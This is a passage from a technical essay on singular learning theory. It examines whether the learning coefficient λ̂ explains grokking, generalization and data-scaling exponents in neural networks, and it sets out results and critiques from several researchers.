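Cullen and colleagues describe their formulas as the first exact ones for nonlinear networks, but Kurumadani lists earlier exact results for some networks with one hidden layer. Cullen and colleagues also report that λ̂, calculated from the training data alone, tracks the start of generalization, which would make it useful for detecting a change that doesn't appear in the training loss.

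Predicting when the change will happen is harder. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, of which 168 grokked. By analogy with a chemical reaction, Lakkapragada hypothesized that the time to grok depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. The correlation had the predicted sign but was weak. In a second experiment, on 60 small networks that compress their inputs, the sign depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. The hypothesis also doesn't match the analogy, because the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in their energies. Lakkapragada leaves measuring that barrier to future work.

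### Training settings and compression

Lau and colleagues also measured λ̂ in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) produced a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Most of the networks reached zero training loss, so this loss could not have distinguished them. The true values of λ are unknown for these networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing λ̂ only between networks that differ in a single setting.

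A low λ should also make a network easier to compress, since a parameter that hardly affects the loss needs little precision. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) formalizes this connection using the minimum description length principle, which favors the model that allows the shortest description of the data. The description has two parts, one specifying the network and the other specifying the data given the network's predictions. The paper proves that there is such a code whose excess length, for large datasets, depends on λ. It also finds that, in the Pythia language models, λ̂ correlates closely with how much practical methods can compress the network.

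### Linking λ̂ to patterns in the data

The value of λ depends on the true distribution of the data, so λ̂ should reflect which patterns a text contains. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), Chen and Murfet split the probabilities of token sequences into patterns, called modes, ranked by strength from common regularities to rare details. They argue that λ̂ is insensitive to modes below a certain strength, so it describes a version of the data without the weakest patterns.

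The formula for a single direction shows how this can happen. A parameter that matters only for a very rare pattern has a tiny effect on the average loss, so its a is small and it contributes almost nothing to λ̂. Lowering the temperature increases nβ, which makes λ̂ sensitive to weaker patterns. A larger dataset has the same effect, because nβ equals n/ln n.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a related idea to change what a network learns. They measured how the sampled loss of each part of a network responds to small changes in the mix of training data. They then arranged these responses in a table and decomposed it into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a structure in the network. In a 3-million-parameter language model, one pair linked repeated sequences to the induction circuit. Giving more weight to the tokens in that pattern made the circuit form sooner, and giving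 them less weight delayed or prevented it.

Wang and Murfet also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They calculated which examples would raise one solution's λ more than the other's. When they retrained with a different mix of those examples, the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm changed.

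These interventions are stronger evidence than observing λ̂ and behaviour change together. However, the most influential bracket strings were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and training on such near misses might favour one algorithm for reasons unrelated to λ.

### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

λ̂ is a property of the loss surface, so researchers can measure it however they trained the network. But the theorems linking λ to prediction error concern Bayesian learners.

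Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to derive a connection between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. They compare late training to a particle diffusing through a porous material, where the pores are the nearly flat regions of the loss surface. The distance travelled grows as the square root of time in ordinary diffusion, but as t^(s/2λ) in their theory, where s measures how freely training spreads through the low-loss region and cannot exceed λ. The measured exponent for a language model with a million parameters was 0.33, so 100 times as many steps would take the network 4.6 times as far, compared with 10 times in ordinary diffusion.

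This support is weaker than it looks because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated s from the measured exponent and λ̂, so the formula could match any power law. The prediction that s stays below λ then means only that the exponent is below 1/2. That is a finding about how slowly networks move, but it doesn't show that λ controls their speed.

Their more direct test compares the solutions themselves. If training reaches a steady state, the theory predicts that the solutions follow the Bayesian posterior at a different temperature, which depends on how accessible each region is. They trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. Gradient descent favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did. After the temperature correction, the two distributions were nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence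 of 0.009. However, they chose the correction's adjustable length scale by checking how well different values fit the observed solutions.

The theory also covers only plain gradient descent with large batches. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory is incomplete for such methods. A language model trained for a single pass over its data may also stop long before it reaches a steady state, if one exists.

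Grokking shows how much gradient descent can differ from Bayesian learning during training. Suppose that a memorizing solution and a general one fit 1,000 examples equally well, and that the general one's λ is lower by 10. Leaving out smaller terms, the general solution is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, times as probable under the posterior. A Bayesian learner would use it immediately, but gradient descent can stay at the memorizing solution for most of training. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing of the switch between them to the training process.

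### Does λ̂ change as the training set grows?

No published study appears to have measured λ̂ in networks trained on larger and larger datasets. Furman and Lau varied the number of examples but kept the network's parameters fixed, so their experiment tests the sampler and not the effect of training on more data.

The closest substitute comes from Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*. They define a network's learning capacity as

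C(n) = −n² × dU/dn

where U is the average test loss after training on n examples. If the loss is L₀ + λ/n, its slope is −λ/n² and C equals λ. C is therefore the value that λ would need to have, at each dataset size, to account for the slope of the learning curve there.

Across about 100 networks trained at each of roughly 15 dataset sizes n, C rose with n. At the largest n, it was still a small fraction of the number of parameters.

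| Network | Training examples | Parameters | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 50,000 | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), Wikipedia text | 2 million | 14 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

In many of the networks, C levelled off at large n, which implies that the loss was falling as 1/n. C did not level off in the LSTM, which matters for language because a power law with an exponent below 1 requires C to keep rising. The levelling-off is partly built into the method, since the team fitted C with an S-shaped curve, but they report that a more flexible fit gave similar estimates.

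C cannot explain the learning curve, because it is calculated from that curve. λ̂ could provide an independent test, since it needs only the training data and a trained network. Researchers would have to train networks on increasing amounts of data, measure λ̂ in each, and check whether it rises at the same rate as C.

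## Can singular learning theory explain the observed data scaling?

In a 2023 introduction to singular learning theory, Jesse Hoogland hoped the field would lead to a unified theory of scaling. But the theory's central result doesn't fit the measured curves. For a fixed model with enough data, the excess loss is λ/n, so ten times the data cuts it to a tenth. Measured data exponents are mostly below 0.4, and at an exponent of 0.3, ten times the data only halves the excess loss.

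Singular learning theory could match the observed scaling if λ grew with the dataset. Whatever form the free energy takes, the expected loss on a new example equals the average increase in free energy from adding one example. We can subtract n times the lowest possible loss from the free energy and define an effective λ as the slope of the remainder against ln n. The excess loss is then close to the effective λ divided by n at every dataset size. If the excess loss falls as n^-0.3, the effective λ must grow as n^0.7, or about fivefold for every tenfold increase in data.

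The measured losses are also too high for λ/n to explain. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has a loss 0.20 nats above what it would reach with unlimited data. The λ of such a model is at most half a billion, so λ/n is at most 0.005 nats, a fortieth of that excess. Treating whole documents as the independent examples doesn't close the gap, because it reduces n and raises the loss per example by the same factor.

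The gap may exist because a hundred tokens per parameter is far too few for the formula to apply, or because language models violate the theory's condition on the variance of the loss. One-pass gradient descent may also learn less from each token than a Bayesian learner would. Kim and colleagues' experiments show that ordinary training wastes data, but their best methods helped only about as much as having five times the data. The exponent of 1 clearly matches only Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited regime, where a small network trains on plentiful data.

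### A list of ever more complex solutions

λ can grow, for example, if the learner keeps moving to more complex solutions as it gets more data. The calculation below is only an illustration, since no published work appears to derive a measured data exponent from λ in this way.

Suppose that parameter space contains a long list of regions. The best solution in region k has an excess loss of k^(−α) and a learning coefficient of k. Leaving out the smaller terms, and the part that is the same for every region, the free energy of region k is

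n k^(−α) + k ln n

The first term falls as k rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the region that holds most of the posterior:

k = (αn / ln n)^(1/(1+α))

Its excess loss is therefore

k^(−α) = (αn / ln n)^(−α/(1+α))

Apart from the logarithm, this is a power law with the same exponent as Hutter's memorizing learner. Estimating the parameters within the region adds a term λ/n, but this is only α/ln n times as large as k^(−α). With α = 1/2, the exponent should approach 1/3.

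| Examples | Region with the most probability, k | Excess loss, k^(−α) | Exponent since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.24 | – |
| 1 million | 1,090 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 83,500 | 0.0035 | 0.31 |
| 1 trillion | 6.9 million | 0.00038 | 0.32 |

The logarithm makes the measured exponent slightly too low, and the difference shrinks slowly. The logarithm appears because the posterior moves to a better region later than is best for prediction, as in the jump from pentagon to hexagon. A learner that always used the region that predicts best would have about half the excess loss at a billion examples.

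The power law in this result comes entirely from the assumed list of regions. If the excess loss of region k were e^(−k), the same balance would give an excess loss of about (ln n)/n. At a million examples, including the loss from estimation, that is roughly 0.000025 nats, about a thousandth of the value in the table. If the list ended at a most complex region, the loss would eventually fall as 1/n.

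More generally, if the excess loss falls as λ^(−a) along the list of solutions, the data exponent is a/(1 + a). An exponent of 0.3 requires a to be about 0.43, so that doubling λ removes about a quarter of the excess loss. Singular learning theory doesn't explain why networks should have solutions related in this way. The list would have to come from the data, perhaps from the frequencies of facts and skills or the importance of features. Nguyen and Barbier's Bayesian calculation has the same structure but doesn't use λ. In their theory, missed features add an error that falls as k^(−(2γ−1)), and setting a = 2γ − 1 in a/(1 + a) gives their exponent, 1 − 1/(2γ).

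If a network with N parameters can hold solutions with λ up to some fixed multiple of N, the illustration also implies that the exponent for model size is α. This is the same relation as in the skills theory, and it conflicts with the corrected Chinchilla fit.

### Why should λ be small for real tasks?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, partly because it describes the limit of infinite data. Skalse expected theorems about that limit to be weaker versions of classical results, such as bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which hold for any number of examples. This comparison is a little unfair, because those bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

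The more important objection concerns which functions a learner favours. Skalse illustrated it with a learner that has 15 parameters and produces polynomials up to degree four. Suppose the constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the learner can produce. Counting parameters would give 15/2.

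A product of five moderate numbers is usually close to zero, so with little data this learner tends to leave out the x⁴ term. A second learner, whose constant term is the product of five parameters and whose coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, tends to leave out the constant term instead. The two learners would perform very differently on small samples from a real task, but λ does not distinguish them because it is 5/2 for both.

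Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, replied that there are two separate questions. The first is why a model with a huge number of parameters need not overfit, which the theory explains by replacing the parameter count with λ. The second is why λ should be small for the functions that networks learn in practice. Murfet agreed that answering the second question requires facts about neural networks, not just about singular models in general. At the time, the theory's only specific results of this kind were for tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks.

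Skalse accepted this description of the disagreement but did not find the first question very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some probability to every computable hypothesis, so having too many parameters would not be a problem in itself. Murfet considered the link between λ and error a real achievement, but thought the theory was mainly useful for understanding sudden changes during learning, not for explaining generalization. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that deep learning researchers want something the theory does not currently provide. Foré added that Skalse's preferred approach could count as learning theory for singular models, and that researchers could study how it relates to λ.

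The second question matters for the data exponent as well as for generalization. An answer would have to specify how λ grows as a network captures more of its data, which was assumed in the list of regions.

### Singular values without a gap

Other critics doubt that λ describes large networks at realistic dataset sizes, even when those networks learn in a Bayesian way. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) accepted that the theorems hold once n is large enough. But the theorems treat the number of parameters as fixed while n grows, and in the worst case they require an n that is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob acknowledged that worst cases are often irrelevant in practice, but gave two examples where the problem seems to be real.

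In the first example, a linear network approximates a matrix as a product of two others. The matrix's singular values measure the strengths of its separate patterns. Singular learning theory gives a reduced λ when some of these values are exactly zero. For the formula to apply, n must also be much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

The weight matrices of trained networks have no such dividing line. Most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, i^(−c), with c between about 0.3 and 0.5. If c is 0.4, the 100th singular value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. To treat the matrix as having exactly 100 patterns, we would need n to be far above 39.8, so that the 100th is visible, and far below 40.1, so that the 101st is not, which is impossible. (These thresholds leave out factors for the size of the matrix and the noise.) The same problem arises for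 any other number of patterns.

Vaintrob reported that truncating the list at any point gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong power law for how it grows, but did not publish the full calculation. The lack of a gap also weakens the illustration above, which used nL_k + λ_k ln n for each region. That formula holds for a fixed region as n grows, but the region in question changed with n.

The second example is modular addition, in networks trained on squared error. Vaintrob cites a mean-field theory, which describes a wide network by the distribution of its neurons' weights instead of each weight separately. In that theory, which experiments support, each neuron's weights are approximately a random draw from one distribution. The main part of the free energy is an amount per neuron, given by a numerical integral over that distribution. This amount differs from λ, which is always rational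 and describes the shape of the loss around particular solutions.

Cullen and colleagues' exact values of λ for modular addition describe the limit of large n, so they don't refute this. Vaintrob later listed the kind of network they studied, shallow with squared activations, among the few cases where λ is the right quantity.

### Exactly singular or nearly singular?

A related objection is that small imperfections remove singularities. If the loss is exactly w⁴, λ is 1/4. If the true loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², λ is 1/2, because the second term dominates near zero. The two terms are equal at w = 0.01, where the total loss is 0.00000002, or 1/50,000,000. A Bayesian learner would therefore behave as if λ were about 1/4 until n reaches roughly 50 million.

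Vaintrob expects such imperfections in nearly every real network. For example, a network of tanh or sigmoid units can closely approximate a polynomial but cannot reproduce it exactly. Some exact degeneracies remain, such as the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, but Vaintrob considers their effect small compared with the degeneracy that researchers measure.

This makes exact singularities less important, though degeneracy still matters as much. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) suggests that the theory needs singularities mainly because it works in the limit of infinite data, where only perfect solutions count. If the perfect solution is a single point, that limit leaves nothing to compare. With finite data, all the parameter settings close to the best one matter, and their volume can be large even if no two of them are exactly equivalent. *My impression of singular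 learning theory* similarly argues that a nearly singular model, in which many parameter settings give very similar functions, should behave much like a singular one.

On this view, λ̂ measures something useful about a network at a particular dataset size, but that quantity may not be λ. Chen and Murfet's argument that λ̂ is insensitive to weak patterns in the data supports this view. When a commenter raised their paper, Vaintrob replied that it doesn't settle the issue, because it simplifies the data distribution but still relies on the geometry of the resulting loss.

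### Learning to output zero

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (Vaintrob, 2026) tests singular learning theory where its assumptions hold, using a model with an exact singularity. The network has one input, 128 hidden tanh units and no biases, which gives it 256 parameters. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the correct output is always zero.

For such inputs, we can write any function the network computes as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of increasingly wiggly curves, each multiplied by a coefficient. The loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients. Only the odd-numbered curves appear because tanh is an odd function. If the input weights are between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of curve k falls roughly as e^(−π√k).

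A learner with n examples can hardly detect a curve whose squared amount is below 1/n, so it is sensitive only to curves with k below about (ln n / π)². That leaves 2 odd curves at 1,000 examples and 10 at a million. If each of these adds 1/2 to λ̂, λ̂ grows as (ln n)², from about 1 to about 5 over that range. Vaintrob could not prove this growth rate. A sampling experiment agreed with it, but Vaintrob noted that sampling is unreliable at the low temperatures involved.

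The post originally gave the limit of λ̂ as 64. A network can represent the zero function by setting all 128 output weights to zero, whatever its input weights are. Each fixed weight contributes 1/2, so this shows only that λ is at most 64. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, pointed out that the true value is much lower, and Watanabe made the same correction by email. Vaintrob agreed and explained that he had misremembered an earlier result.

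The limit is much lower because the higher curves almost vanish when the input weights are small. The first 11 terms of 1 + 3 + 5 + … add up to 121 of the 128 input weights, and the remaining 7 count as 7/23 of the next term. Kurumadani's counting rule, which assumes bounded inputs, therefore gives 2λ = 11 + 7/23, or λ of about 5.65.

Vaintrob replied that the correction doesn't change the basic issue, but it does change the conclusion for this network. With 64 as the limit, the first 128 odd curves would all have to be detectable. By the rough formula above, that takes e^(π√255), or about 10²², examples. With 5.65 as the limit, 11 or 12 curves are enough, which takes 2 to 4 million examples. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is still far below the numbers in the original post.

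Part of the argument still holds. Four million examples is still over 10,000 per parameter, while Chinchilla's rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of examples needed also rises quickly with width. With 10,000 hidden units, λ would be 50, and it would take about 10¹⁹ examples to detect the 100 curves. At any realistic dataset size, λ̂ for the wider network would be well below λ.

Gerraty objected that other networks need not behave this way. In linear networks, and in some ReLU networks, λ stops depending on width once the network is wide enough, so the number of examples needed to reach the limit may not grow with width. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks. The original post's claim that the conclusion holds for any analytic activation function is therefore too strong.

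Even if λ̂ grows as (ln n)², it grows much too slowly to produce the exponents of language models. Between 1,000 and a million examples, λ̂ quadruples, so the excess loss falls by a factor of 250, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.8. To get an exponent of 0.3, the squared amounts would have to fall as a power law, i^(−q), instead of almost exponentially. The number of detectable patterns would then grow as n^(1/q), and q would have to be about 1.4. Like the kernel theory, this account explains a power law in the loss by assuming one in the strengths of the patterns.

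Vaintrob still thinks singularities matter for realistic networks, but mainly in small parts of them, such as the few wave patterns a network uses for modular addition. Their role may be like that of symmetry in physics, which helped physicists discover phenomena that also occur in systems without exact symmetry. Vaintrob describes this view as speculation.

### Do the leading terms dominate?

The same disagreement came up in 2026 in the comments on the blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. Kaarel Hänni argued that a theory of the limit where the number of examples is large is a strange way to study networks with more parameters than examples. Hänni also doubted the local analysis's assumption that the parameter settings implementing a given function usually form a small region around one point.

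A defender of the theory replied that most of its mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the expected loss. Its formulas become more accurate as the sample size n grows, but that is true of many successful approximations in physics and statistics, and only experiments can show where they work. The defender cited the examples in Watanabe's textbooks as evidence that the effects do not require an enormous n.

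Hänni narrowed the question to whether the leading terms, nL and λ ln n, are larger than the terms the theory leaves out. Hänni guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly before n is large enough for the leading terms to dominate, and was most confident of this for very wide networks. Hänni also disagreed that only experiments can settle the matter, since researchers can estimate the neglected terms or work out particular cases exactly.

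Suppose that two solutions fit equally well, that one has a λ lower by 100, and that the neglected terms favour the other by 1,000 nats. That isn't much for a network with many parameters, since 10,000 parameters could supply it by contributing 0.1 nats each. The solution with the lower λ is preferred only once 100 ln n exceeds 1,000, at about 22,000 examples. If the neglected terms differ by 2,000 nats, it takes about 485 million examples. Because the advantage of a lower λ grows only with ln n, doubling the difference in the neglected terms squares the number of examples required.

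The evidence so far varies with the size of the network. In Chen and colleagues' 18-parameter network, the leading terms alone predicted the jump from pentagon to hexagon within a factor of two. Vaintrob accepts that the theory works for models of roughly this size. The 256-parameter network would need millions of examples to reach its limit. Nobody appears to have calculated the neglected terms for a language model.

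The defender also conceded that singular learning theory does not explain why networks trained by gradient descent generalize. It shows only that a Bayesian learner with a very large model need not generalize badly, which is a weaker claim. The defender expects future work to show that Bayesian probabilities predict much of where gradient descent ends up. Deriving the data exponent would also require this link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, because all the measured exponents come from networks trained by gradient descent.
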